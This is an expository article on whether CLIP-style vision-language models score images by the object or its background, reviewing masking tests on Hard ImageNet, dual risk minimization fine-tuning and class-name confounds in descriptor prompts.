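# Testing whether image-text similarity in vision-language models depends on the object or its background

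## How a vision-language model scores an image, and what removing part of it can show

A vision-language model relates images to text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, takes a photograph and a sentence and returns a similarity score, a number for how well the two match. To use it as a classifier, one writes a sentence for each class and picks the class whose sentence scores highest. The score depends on the whole picture, and a photograph of a cougar usually also shows rocks, scrub or snow. A high score for "cougar" may therefore come mostly from the animal or mostly from its habitat. Which one it is makes little practical difference unless the cougar appears in a different setting.

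Researchers pull the two apart by editing the picture. They take out the background, or the object, and score what remains.

### Training on captioned photographs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, mostly words and article names from Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and scales that list to length one. The inner product of the two lists is then their cosine similarity, also called the affinity:

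$$A(x,t)=\langle f(x),\,g(t)\rangle$$

Here $f(x)$ and $g(t)$ are the normalised embeddings of image $x$ and text $t$. The affinity can reach 1, but a well-matched image and text often score only about 0.3.

Training works on batches of 32,768 pairs. Any image in a batch could in principle go with any text, which makes about a billion possible pairings, and only 32,768 of them are real. For each image $x_i$ with its true caption $t_i$, training reduces the loss

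$$\ell(x_i)=-\ln\frac{\exp(A(x_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(A(x_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and $\tau$, the temperature, is a number that the model learns along with everything else. The loss is small when the true caption has a clearly higher affinity than the rest. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images.

This objective does not specify which part of the photograph the caption refers to. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models* (Buettner and Kovashka, 2023) gives "A very large furry brown bear on a rock by the water" as a typical caption. It describes the animal, its looks and its surroundings together, and training matches the whole caption to the whole picture. Even if the caption were only "a bear", the surroundings would still be useful. Few of the other captions in the batch belong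 to pictures of forests, so an image embedding that encodes the presence of trees helps to identify the right caption. Buettner and Kovashka raise the possibility that a model may recognise a bear by the forest behind it.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, derive the effect from the loss itself. They split each image embedding into a part due to the object, a part due to the background and a part due to the combination, and do the same for the text. When an object $o$ and a background $b$ often occur together, the gradient of the loss strengthens the combined part. It also raises the similarity between the background's part of the image embedding and the object's part of the text embedding, so that a lake, for instance, moves closer to the word for a bird that lives on lakes. The relevant measure of "often"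 is pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(o,b)=\log\frac{p(o,b)}{p(o)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero when the two occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and positive when they occur together more often. Only a training set that spread every object evenly over every background would avoid the effect. The cap of 20,000 pairs per query falls far short of this because it limits how often a query appears but not what appears with it.

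An experiment supports the link to captions. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, computed the PMI of word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset built to resemble CLIP's training data. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from an ImageNet class (ImageNet is a standard dataset of labelled photographs) with a second thing, and tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M on them. The model's accuracy on the object rose with the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.97. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for pairs in the top 5% of PMI values than for pairs in the bottom 5%.

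Generated pictures of odd pairs might be worse pictures, though Qu and Xie judged them realistic. Their second experiment avoids much of this problem by using real ImageNet photographs, into which they pasted a small picture of something else, at most a tenth of the original's size. The correlation fell to 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points. Larger models did only slightly better, with the gap on the generated images going from 14.8 points in the smallest model tested to 13.4 in the largest. The second thing in each picture is an added item and often not a background in the ordinary sense, so applying these results to places takes some extrapolation. The extrapolation is small, because the training objective treats a broom in the corner the same way as a beach behind the object.

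### From affinities to a class

CLIP can classify images for a task on which nobody has trained it, and this use goes by the name of zero-shot classification. One writes a text $t_y$ for each class $y$, computes the affinities, and turns them into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(A(x,t_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(A(x,t_{y'})/\tau)}$$

This is the training formula with the class texts in place of a batch's captions. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, and the example below uses that value.

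In an invented example with two classes, a photograph has an affinity of 0.27 with "an image of a cougar" and 0.25 with "an image of a house cat". Dividing by $\tau=0.01$ gives 27 and 25. The ratio of the exponentials is $e^{2}\approx 7.4$, so the probabilities are 0.88 for the cougar and 0.12 for the house cat. If an edit to the background lowers the cougar's affinity to 0.24 and leaves the house cat's unchanged, the difference becomes −0.01, the cougar's probability drops to 0.27, and the predicted class changes. If the edit instead lowers both affinities by 0.03, the probabilities do not change. The prediction depends only on the margin, which is the difference in affinity between the classes, whereas the paired tests described below measure the affinity of a single text.

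### Names, descriptors and descriptions

The score depends on the text as well as the image, and a class can be worded in several ways. The simplest is a default prompt, which names the class and little else, such as "an image of a cougar". Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a {label}." beat the bare class name by 1.3 points on ImageNet, probably because single words were rare among the training texts. A bare name can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for crane the bird and crane the construction machine.

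A descriptor is a short phrase for one visual attribute, which usually follows the class name, as in "a toucan which has a large, brightly colored bill". Researchers began using language models to write such text in 2022. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) asked GPT-3 for features that help distinguish a class in a photo, attached each to the class name, and averaged the resulting scores. In *What does a platypus look like?*, published at about the same time, Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write whole sentences, such as "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes."

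Both methods raised accuracy over a default prompt with the same CLIP models. Both also keep the class name, and Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* that accuracy collapses without it. The texts can also describe things other than the object. For example, the features GPT-3 listed for a barber shop included a cash register.

A concept description omits the class name and is meant to exclude the surroundings. In *Dual Risk Minimization*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) wanted text that would match only the object, to use in further training of CLIP. They asked GPT-4 to describe the visual features of each class in one short sentence, leaving out its function, surroundings and usual environment. GPT-4 described the cougar as "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head". The exact wording seems to matter little. When they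 had GPT-4 write three descriptions for each animal in a set of wildlife photographs, the affinities varied across versions with a standard deviation of 0.006, against a mean of 0.266.

### Core and spurious features

Core features are visual features that belong to the object and define its class. Spurious features often occur with the class in the training data but do not define it. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) counts limbs as a core feature for "dog" and treats nearby items, such as a vase or flowers, as spurious. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives an otter's fur as an example of a core feature and notes that spurious features may also appear in images of other classes. A background is spurious nearly by definition.

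The word "spurious" suggests something false or harmful, which is too strong. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two things. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 used the word in this sense. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to hold on new data. Another 104 objected that a feature was irrelevant to the task, which depends on how the task is defined. One of Bell and Wang's examples is an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench. If "tench" is the only available label, the angler is irrelevant to the task, though he was relevant to the photographer. They also note that a correlation without a causal link can be reliable. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow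 the phase of the moon, so each predicts the other.

Background can be useful evidence in the same way. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, show a car that CLIP labels "plug" in a tight crop and "car" in the full image, and an apple that it recognises with 99% confidence in the crop but calls a tennis ball in the full image. Cropping can also help or hurt accuracy over whole datasets. For SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, cropping to the object lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 82.1% to 77.2%, but raised it from 60.9% to 64.6% on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Janouskova and colleagues suggest that some of the ImageNet loss may come from boxes drawn around the wrong thing, so the five-point drop probably overestimates the background's contribution there. The gain on ImageNet-A is harder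 to explain by bad boxes, which should lower accuracy.

Relying on the background is therefore a fault only where the correlation between object and background breaks. Janouskova and colleagues also show a photograph of such a case, a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow suggests a snow leopard. In Peng and colleagues' account, the combination of cheetah and snow was rare in training and so adds little to the score for "cheetah", while the snow by itself adds to the score of whichever class usually appears in it. If that contribution outweighs the evidence from the animal, the prediction is wrong. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) treats it as established that backgrounds alone can carry significant information about the class and that models often fail on objects in unusual places.

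### The paired test

The test begins with a mask, a map of which pixels belong to the object and which to the background. With the mask one makes two edited versions of a photograph. The object-only image keeps the object and replaces the background with something neutral, such as a plain colour. The background-only image keeps the background and covers the object or paints it over. The model then scores the original and both edited versions against the same text, and for each edited version $x'$ one computes the relative score change:

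$$\Delta=\frac{A(x',t)-A(x,t)}{A(x,t)}$$

A value of −0.30 means that the edit removed 30% of the original affinity.

Li and colleagues tested a photograph of a balance beam with two texts. With the default prompt, the affinity was 0.367 for the original image, 0.262 without the background (−28.6%) and 0.395 without the beam (+7.6%). With the concept description of the beam, it was 0.286 for the original image, 0.281 without the background (−1.7%) and 0.123 without the beam (−57.0%). The model and the three images were the same in both runs, so the result depends on the text as well as the image, and "CLIP relies on the background" is too loose a summary unless it specifies the text.

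There are four possible outcomes.

| Background removed | Object removed | The score is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| little change | large fall | the object |
| large fall | little change | the background |
| large fall | large fall | both |
| little change | little change | neither |

Peng and colleagues split the affinity into parts, which helps to interpret the effect of removing the object or the background. Leaving aside a residual, $A \approx O+B+R$, where $O$ comes from the object, $B$ from the background and $R$ from the two occurring together. These terms are averages over many images, so the sum is only a guide for a single edited photograph. Removing the background takes away $B$, removing the object takes away $O$, and either removal also takes away $R$ because the two no longer occur together.

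The concept description of the balance beam gave the first outcome, which suggests that $O$ makes up most of the score and that the text matched core features. Such a score should not fall much when the object appears in a new place.

The default prompt for the same photograph gave the second result. The gymnasium without a beam matched "balance beam" slightly better than the gymnasium with one. Such a score would be a poor way to check whether a beam is present. It might still sort photographs correctly as long as balance beams appear in gymnasiums, and whether that is good enough depends on the photographs it is expected to sort.

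When each removal causes a large fall, the object and the background may each contribute on their own, or the score may depend on their appearing together. Adding the two falls can sometimes distinguish these explanations. The sum is $O+B+2R$, which is the original affinity plus $R$. If the sum is greater than the original affinity, $R$ must be positive, meaning that the familiar combination adds something that neither part supplies alone. Peng and colleagues regard this term as helpful when the object and background belong together, and their method for correcting CLIP's scores keeps it while subtracting the effect of the background alone.

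The last outcome, little change under either edit, is the easiest to misread because it has two possible explanations. The object and the background may carry the same information, so that either is enough alone. A photograph of a skier on a ski run might behave this way for the text "skiing". Alternatively, the score for the text may barely depend on what is in the picture and consist mostly of baseline affinity, the similarity that CLIP gives to almost any image and text, related or not.

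## Class names against descriptions on Hard ImageNet

Li and colleagues chose the balance beam photograph as an illustration. They also ran the paired test on 19,097 photographs from 15 classes, scoring each against a default prompt and a concept description. On average, removing the object barely changed the default prompt's score but cut the description's score by more than half. The photographs came from Hard ImageNet, a dataset of objects that image classifiers tend to recognise by their surroundings. This makes the contrast between the two texts easy to see but limits how far the results generalise to other photographs.

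### Fifteen objects with conspicuous surroundings

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) is a dataset of 15 ImageNet classes chosen using the results of Salient ImageNet. For each class, Salient ImageNet identified the five internal features that contributed most to the class's score in a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Annotators then judged whether each feature responded to the object or to something else. Most responded to the object, but in these 15 classes none of the five did. The classes are balance beam, baseball player, dog sled, gymnastic horizontal bar, hockey puck, howler monkey, keyboard space bar, miniskirt, patio, seat belt, ski, snorkel, sunglasses, swimming cap and volleyball.

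Salient ImageNet derived its masks from the features that responded to the object, so it had no masks for these classes. Moayeri and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to draw them. To qualify, a worker had to outline one image from each class and reach an intersection-over-union of at least 0.65 with the correct masks. Intersection-over-union is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. To check quality, the researchers mixed images with known masks into the real work, and the average score on these images was 0.76.

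Five workers outlined the object in each of the 750 validation images, and a majority vote settled each pixel. Li and colleagues used the 19,097 training images, whose masks were not made this way. On the validation images, a small minority of individual outlines barely overlapped the majority's mask, so some of the training masks are probably completely wrong. Such errors would mostly make the measured effects smaller, since an edit that misses the object leaves it in the picture.

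The objects in Hard ImageNet are smaller and further from the centre than those in RIVAL10, an earlier dataset with masks for more typical ImageNet subjects. Hockey pucks and swimming caps are small. Skis and space bars are so elongated that a square picture of one has to include a lot of other things, and a snorkel or a balance beam usually appears with something much larger. Howler monkeys and baseball players are exceptions because they are fairly large and central. For these, Moayeri and colleagues suspect that dense foliage and the green and brown of a baseball field are very easy to detect.

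A classifier can therefore get these classes right without finding the object, and Moayeri and colleagues showed that classifiers often do. They greyed out the object and had DeiT, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, classify the image among all 1,000 classes. It still chose the original class more than half of the time. It also did so when they greyed out the whole box around the object, which hides the object's outline too, or covered the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. In a version of DeiT with a new final layer for these 15 classes only, greying out the object lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 84.2%, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. A test that added noise to the object or the background also indicated reliance on context. DeiT never trained on captions, so heavy reliance on context in these photographs is not unique to CLIP.

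"Background" here means everything outside the mask, so removing it takes away much more than scenery. For a dog sled, the background includes the dogs; for a miniskirt, the legs; and for a space bar, all the other keys.

### Two texts, three versions of each photograph

The default prompts had the form "An image of balance beam". For the concept descriptions, Li and colleagues used the same GPT-4 instruction that produced the description of a cougar as tawny and small-headed. It tells GPT-4 not to mention function or surroundings, and gives an example answer that describes a goldfish as having "a long, golden body with back fins". Excluding surroundings matters because earlier work had asked language models to describe an image from the internet, which encourages them to mention the setting.

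A language model does not always follow such an instruction. When Li and colleagues tried other models on a list of animals, GPT-3.5 sometimes included things no photograph can show, such as a bird's distinctive call. They did not check every description GPT-4 wrote, and they found its descriptions inaccurate for some medical images. Such errors are less likely for volleyballs and seat belts.

The mean affinities over all 19,097 photographs were as follows.

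| Text | Original | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.3473 | 0.2393 (−31.1%) | 0.3407 (−1.9%) |
| Concept description | 0.2660 | 0.2387 (−10.3%) | 0.1180 (−55.6%) |

The text affects the score, since the default prompt and the description produced opposite patterns on the same edited pictures. The amount of picture left after each edit therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although it could by itself produce the default prompt's pattern. The objects here are small, so removing the background leaves a mostly empty picture, while removing the object leaves the picture nearly whole. A score that tracked only how much of the picture was left would fall steeply after the first edit and hardly at all after the second.

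The two edited versions can also be compared directly. The object alone had a mean score of 0.239 under both the default prompt and the description. The background alone averaged 0.341 under the default prompt and 0.118 under the description, a difference of 0.223.

This suggests a milder reading of the 1.9% fall than that the object has no effect on similarity to the class name. The name may match the object about as well as the description does, but also match the usual surroundings so well that the object adds almost nothing when they are present. Equal scores for different texts are weak evidence of equally good matches, though, because each text has its own baseline similarity to images. Li and colleagues give no score for an empty picture, which would help to separate a real match from this baseline.

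Li and colleagues averaged the scores first and then computed the percentage change. Averaging the percentage changes of individual photographs can give a different answer. Suppose one photograph scores 0.40 before and after an edit and another falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The mean score falls from 0.30 to 0.25, or 16.7%, but the mean of the two changes is −25%. Affinities within one class usually lie closer together than this, so the difference is probably small here.

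A greater concern is that increases and decreases cancel out in an average. Removing the object raised the default prompt's score for the balance beam, and raised it by 10.2% for a photograph of a gymnast's horizontal bar. If the mean score fell by 1.9%, the scores for some other photographs must have fallen by more than that. The averages do not show whether a few classes account for most of the decreases.

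### The photographs behind the averages

For the balance-beam photograph, the empty gymnasium scored 0.133 higher than the beam on its own with the default prompt, which uses the class name. With the description, the beam scored 0.158 higher than the gymnasium. A system using these scores to pick the image containing a balance beam would choose correctly only with the description.

It is unclear why removing the beam raised the default prompt's score. The beam may have covered something that matched the phrase better, or the fill itself may have matched it. The rise is small, and one photograph is not enough to identify the cause.

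The table gives the relative score changes that Li and colleagues report after removing the background from six photographs, each from a different class.

| Class | Concept description | Default prompt | Concept description's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance beam | "A long, thin piece of wood or metal elevated off the ground" | −28.6% | −1.7% |
| Horizontal bar | "Long metal or wood bar held up by upright supports" | −19.8% | +5.8% |
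| Howler monkey | "Four-limbed silhouette with a long tail and a large throat" | −32.9% | −4.2% |
| Hockey puck | "A small, hard, round black rubber disc" | −23.3% | +7.1% |
| Volleyball | "A round, inflated ball made of synthetic leather or rubber" | −27.3% | +2.1% |
| Seat belt | "Flat, narrow strap with a metal buckle" | −18.6% | +2.1% |

In four of the six photographs, the description fitted better after the background was removed. This makes sense for the puck, since a picture of only a puck contains little that the description leaves out. However, the six examples favour descriptions more than the full dataset does. None of their descriptions lost more than 4.2%, while the average loss over all the photographs was 10.3%. The average gap between class names and descriptions is 27 percentage points in the examples and 21 in the full set. Descriptions are less sensitive to the background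 than names are, but the six photographs overstate the difference.

### How much the comparison supports

Li and colleagues conclude that affinities with concept descriptions are reliable indicators of core features. Because of several aspects of the study's design, their results support only the narrower claim that, on these photographs, the affinities depended much more on the object than on the background.

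Besides differing in subject, the default prompts name the class and the descriptions do not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding visual detail from the effect of dropping the name. Many of the names also contain a word for the activity or for something nearby, such as "dog sled", "hockey puck", "swimming cap", "baseball player", "keyboard space bar" and "gymnastic horizontal bar". A picture of a team of dogs in the snow matches part of the phrase "dog sled", so a high score may be a correct response to the text. For a name like "ski" or "snorkel", a high score without the object is better evidence of an association that CLIP learned in training. A breakdown by class would help to separate these two explanations, but Li and colleagues give only the overall means.

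All 15 classes are in the dataset because a classifier relied on their context, so the default prompt's 1.9% is probably near the low end of the range across ImageNet and should not be used as an estimate for classes such as "goldfish". The selection does not favor the descriptions in the same way. Strong context gives a text more opportunity to respond to the background, yet the descriptions lost only a tenth of their score without it.

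The experiment is also limited because it scores only the text of the correct class, so it does not measure the margin over other classes. "A long, thin piece of wood or metal" would describe a horizontal bar or a ski nearly as well as a balance beam. If the descriptions of all three classes score high on a photograph of a beam, the score for the beam's description reflects the object but does not identify it. With the default prompt, a high score may instead come from the background. An empty gymnasium may score high for "balance beam" and even higher for "gymnastic horizontal bar".

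The paper also does not name the model behind the Hard ImageNet averages, though it describes fine-tuning experiments on three sizes of CLIP. It does not state what filled the removed regions or give any measure of spread. The instructions Li and colleagues published with their code cover the fine-tuned models but do not mention this test.

The lack of a reported spread is no reason to doubt the averages. With 19,097 photographs, even a standard deviation of 0.05 would give a standard error of about 0.0004, far below the differences between the two texts. But without a spread, readers can't tell how consistent the effect is from one photograph or class to the next, and any generalisation to new classes rests on a sample of 15 classes.

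The fill's effect is harder to rule out. If Li and colleagues filled the object's exact outline with a flat colour, its silhouette stayed visible and may have kept the default prompt's score up. But both texts were scored against the same silhouettes, and the description lost more than half its score. A fill could still favour one text over another, for instance if a flat black region happened to match "round black rubber disc".

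Li and colleagues report using CLIP's standard image preparation in all their experiments, which resizes each image and keeps only the central square. Moayeri and colleagues found that the same kind of crop, as used for ImageNet classifiers, often cuts off large parts of the objects in Hard ImageNet and sometimes removes them entirely. Where the object was already outside the crop, deleting it changed nothing, which pulls the average change for both texts towards zero. This may partly explain why the default prompt's average change was only 1.9%, but it cannot explain why the two texts differ.

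### From a measurement to a training method

Li and colleagues ran the comparison to justify a new way of fine-tuning CLIP. Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of a particular task, raises accuracy on pictures like those examples but often makes the model less reliable on others. One reason is that ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average error on the training set, so it reinforces any feature that predicts the label there, including the background.

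Their method, dual risk minimization, adds a limit on the error in the worst setting the model might face. A setting, or domain, could be a country or a group of camera locations. In its ideal form the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\;R_s(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{d}R_d(\theta)\le\alpha$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $R_s$ is the risk (the average loss) in the training domain, $R_d$ is the risk in domain $d$, and $\alpha$ is the highest risk one will accept. Nobody can compute the maximum, because most domains are not in the training data. Li and colleagues argue that over a diverse enough set of domains, any background cue will mislead somewhere, so a model with a low worst-case risk must rely on core features. They therefore replace the worst-case risk with the distance from an ideal model that sees only core features:

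$$\min_{\theta}\;R_s(\theta;T^{\mathrm{df}})+\lambda\,R_s^{c}(\theta;T^{\mathrm{cd}})$$

Here $R_s$ is the loss of a classifier that uses the default prompts $T^{\mathrm{df}}$, with the ordinary labels as its target. $R_s^c$ is the loss of a classifier that uses the concept descriptions $T^{\mathrm{cd}}$, with the ideal model's predictions as its target. Both classifiers use the same CLIP model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the core-feature term. The substitution assumes that the object is visible enough to identify, which is not always true.

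The ideal model does not exist, so its predictions have to be estimated. The Hard ImageNet result is relevant because, if an image's affinity with a description depends mainly on the object, the original CLIP's affinities can stand in for a judgement based on core features. Li and colleagues turn these affinities into soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes instead of putting it all on one. A photograph that clearly shows a cougar should get a soft label close to 1 for "cougar", and one with the animal half hidden in scrub should get a lower value.

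The obvious way to compute them is the softmax from zero-shot classification, and it works badly. Li and colleagues found that the description of a class often has a high affinity with photographs in which that class is absent, by an amount that varies from class to class. They correct for this by rescaling within each class. Let $\xi(x,y)=\exp(A(x,t_y)/\tau)$, where $t_y$ is the description of class $y$. Then

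$$\gamma(x,y)=\frac{\xi(x,y)-\min_{x'}\xi(x',y)}{\max_{x'}\xi(x',y)-\min_{x'}\xi(x',y)}$$

where $x'$ runs over the training images with label $y$. The true class gets the probability $\gamma$, and the other classes share the remainder in proportion to their own values of $\gamma$.

An invented example shows how strict this is. Suppose the affinities of cougar photographs with the cougar description run from 0.20 to 0.30, and $\tau$ is 0.01 as before. A photograph at 0.298 gets $\gamma\approx e^{-0.2}\approx 0.82$. If the only other classes have values of 0.2 and 0.1, they split the remaining 0.18 into 0.12 and 0.06. A photograph at 0.25, halfway down the range, gets less than 0.01 for "cougar", because the exponential magnifies small differences in affinity. The core-feature term then trains the description classifier not to answer "cougar" on that photograph, while the default-prompt classifier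 still learns to answer "cougar" from the ordinary label. In effect, the method relies on the classifier that may use context to classify unclear photographs.

### Results on wildlife cameras

Li and colleagues tested the method's components separately on iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The training photographs come from 200 locations, and the out-of-distribution test photographs come from other locations, so the animals appear against unfamiliar backgrounds. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. The starting point is FLYP, an existing method that fine-tunes CLIP with default prompts and CLIP's own training loss. All scores below are for CLIP ViT-L/14.

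| Fine-tuning | Text used for prediction | Training locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | default prompts | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| Dual risk | default prompts | 60.4 | 45.1 |
| Dual risk | concept descriptions | 54.8 | 47.2 |
| Dual risk | both | 61.8 | 49.2 |
| Dual risk, without normalisation | both | 32.1 | 24.2 |
| Dual risk, soft labels from default prompts | both | 54.4 | 45.1 |
| Dual risk, ordinary labels only | both | 57.3 | 45.1 |

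Without the rescaling, the score at new locations drops from 49.2 to 24.2, far worse than using no descriptions. This matters for the Hard ImageNet averages because a description can lose half its affinity when its object disappears and still score so high on photographs of other things that the raw affinities make poor labels. The soft labels became useful only after Li and colleagues compared each photograph with others of the same class. They also used the true label to build the soft labels, which are therefore available in training but not for new photographs.

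The source of the soft labels also matters. At new locations, soft labels built from default prompts gave 45.1, 3.2 points above FLYP, and those built the same way from concept descriptions gave 49.2, 7.3 points above. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the extra term whichever text supplies the labels, perhaps because the term keeps the model close to the original CLIP. The descriptions account for the other 4.1 points. This gain fits the claim that descriptions carry better information about the animal, and unlike the affinity test, it measures how well the model tells species apart. The exact wording of the descriptions again had little effect. On a smaller CLIP model, descriptions from five language models gave scores between 38.7 and 40.5, compared with 35.6 for FLYP.

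To predict with both texts, Li and colleagues take a weighted average of the probabilities from the two classifiers. On iWildCam the best value of $\lambda$ was 3, which by their default rule gives the descriptions three quarters of the weight. The default prompts did better than the descriptions at the training locations (60.4 against 54.8) and worse at new locations (45.1 against 47.2). One would expect this if the class names depend on context that holds at the training locations and partly fails elsewhere. The combination did better than either text alone at both sets of locations.

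Adding the classifier that relies more on context raised the score at new locations from 47.2 to 49.2, which suggests that context can help there as well as mislead. Li and colleagues give the example of skis hidden by snow, where the slope and the skier are still good evidence that skis are present. Similarly, context can help when a photograph taken at night shows only half an animal, and some habitats remain informative from one camera to the next.

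Averaging two classifiers can also help just because they make different mistakes, and a class name carries information about the animal as well as its habitat. In another experiment, the researchers trained one model with only the default prompts and another with only the core-feature term, then averaged the predictions. The combination scored 45.7 at new locations, slightly below the core-feature model's 46.3. Averaging is therefore not enough to produce the gain, and training the two classifiers together seems to matter. How much of the gain comes from context is still unclear, because none of these experiments removed the backgrounds.

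### Later work

No replication of the Hard ImageNet comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest later study, *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with FLYP lowered its accuracy by four to five percentage points on birds shown against the wrong habitat and raised it by less than a point on birds in their usual habitat. This supports the premise that training with class names strengthens reliance on context.

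Kim and colleagues' remedy adds surroundings to the class name, as in "a photo of a cat in the mountains", whereas Li and colleagues describe the object without its surroundings. During fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues keep the model's responses to such texts close to those of the original CLIP, to keep it from learning more associations between classes and surroundings.

Both papers report accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16 on the same four variants of ImageNet. Dual risk minimization averages 64.3%, compared with 60.5% for FLYP in the same paper, and StarFT averages 64.4%, compared with 60.6% for FLYP. StarFT reaches about the same accuracy as dual risk minimization without using concept descriptions, so the ImageNet gains are weak evidence that descriptions isolate the object. The iWildCam comparison between soft labels from names and soft labels from descriptions is better evidence.

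## What descriptions contribute once the class name is taken away

Concept descriptions add visual detail and leave out the class name. Several groups have separated these two changes by deleting either the name or the detail from the prompt and measuring accuracy on the same photographs. Nearly all of the accuracy depends on the name. This seems to conflict with the Hard ImageNet averages, in which the affinity with a nameless description fell by more than half when the object was removed.

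### Deleting the name

Gare and colleagues tested Menon and Vondrick's GPT-3 descriptors on ImageNet, using a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They compared the class name alone, the name followed by a descriptor, and the descriptor alone, again averaging over each class's descriptors. The table gives accuracy in percent, including on drawings (ImageNet-Sketch) and on cartoons, paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R).

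| Text | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 55.3 | 31.6 | 58.1 |
| Name with descriptors | 59.5 | 33.8 | 57.3 |
| Descriptors without the name | 15.5 | 9.6 | 17.9 |

Adding descriptors to the class name raises CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about four points, and then deleting the name lowers it by 44. Gare and colleagues call this the class-name confound. As long as the name is in the prompt, higher accuracy is not evidence that CLIP found the listed attributes in the picture. Explaining a prediction by saying that the strawberry is red and has seeds requires a test without the word "strawberry".

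The descriptors still carry some information, since 15.5% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. In *PEEB*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the descriptors' contribution on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They ran Menon and Vondrick's method with the correct descriptors, then again after swapping each descriptor for one from an arbitrary other species.

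| Accuracy on CUB-200 (%) | Correct descriptors | Swapped descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| With the name | 53.78 | 52.88 |
| Without the name | 5.89 | 0.59 |

Chance accuracy is 0.5%. Without class names, correct descriptors do about ten times better than swapped ones, so they carry some information about the species. Swapping the descriptors lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point when the names are included.

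CLIP also has to have learned the name. When Pham and colleagues replaced each common name with the scientific one, so that "Painted Bunting" became "Passerina ciris", accuracy fell from 53.78% to 7.66%, even though the correct descriptors were still in the prompt. The scientific name is much rarer on the internet than the common one.

Buettner and Kovashka found a similar pattern on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the ImageNet classes. Replacing the class name with "an object" lowered scores by up to 40.5 points. Deleting the adjectives from the descriptors, or replacing them with random ones, made almost no difference. In one-sentence descriptions, which contain more adjectives, replacing them with random ones lowered scores by 4.1 points.

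None of these researchers edited the photographs, so we cannot tell from their results whether a name raises accuracy by matching the bird, its habitat or both.

### Random words in place of descriptors

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether the meaning of the descriptions contributes to the gain from adding them to the class name. They kept Menon and Vondrick's template but filled it with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters, such as "jmhj". With CLIP ViT-B/32, average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% for the plain prompt, 58.56% for GPT-3's descriptors and 58.57% for the random text. On ImageNet the random text was slightly ahead of the descriptors, at 63.31% against 63.12%.

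Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over prompts. The affinity is an inner product, so averaging the affinities of $n$ prompts is the same as comparing the image with the average of their embeddings:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\langle f(x),g(t_d)\rangle=\Big\langle f(x),\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}g(t_d)\Big\rangle$$

All $n$ prompts contain the class name. Averaging keeps what the prompts share and reduces the effect of any one prompt's wording, which works just as well if the rest of each prompt is nonsense. Another of their results fits this account. Over eleven datasets, replacing the mean with each class's highest affinity lowered accuracy from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the plain prompt's 55.01%. If the benefit came from one especially apt descriptor, the highest affinity should have worked at least as well as the mean.

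Averaging cannot fully explain the results, though. When Roth and colleagues gave each class the complete descriptor list of another class, the eight-dataset average fell to 55.03%, which is worse than using no descriptors. CLIP therefore does respond to what the added words mean. A consistently wrong list hurts performance, even though a correct one adds little to the class name.

Using the class name only once excludes the averaging effect more cleanly. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) scored each class with one text containing its name, plus several descriptors that omitted it, and reported accuracy at the best weighting of the two. GPT-3's descriptors raised accuracy from 61.87% to 61.99% on ImageNet and from 51.69% to 51.79% on CUB-200. These gains of about a tenth of a point are probably a fairer measure of what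 the descriptors add to a known name than the larger gains from repeating the name in every prompt.

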